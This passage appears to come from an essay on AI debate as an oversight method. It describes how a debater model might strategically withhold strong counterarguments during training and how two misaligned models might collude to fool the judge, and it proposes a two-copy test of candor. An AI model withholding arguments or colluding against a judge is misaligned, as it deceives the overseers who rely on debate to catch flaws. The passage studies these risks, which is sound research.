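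An opponent can also stay silent. Buhl and colleagues warn that a model might avoid using certain good counterarguments in training to keep people from learning of them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that two misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, though they expect training to prevent this if it starts before the models are inclined to cooperate. A more ordinary risk is that both debaters, as copies of one model, overlook the same flaw. If neither notices that drivers in the other city had better trains, $p$ is zero for that flaw, however much Bob would gain by exposing it.

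DeepMind's experiment measured whether Alice's solutions were correct, not whether she said where they were weak. Researchers could use the two-copy test proposed earlier to see how training with Bob affects candor, by training one copy of a model with him and the other without.
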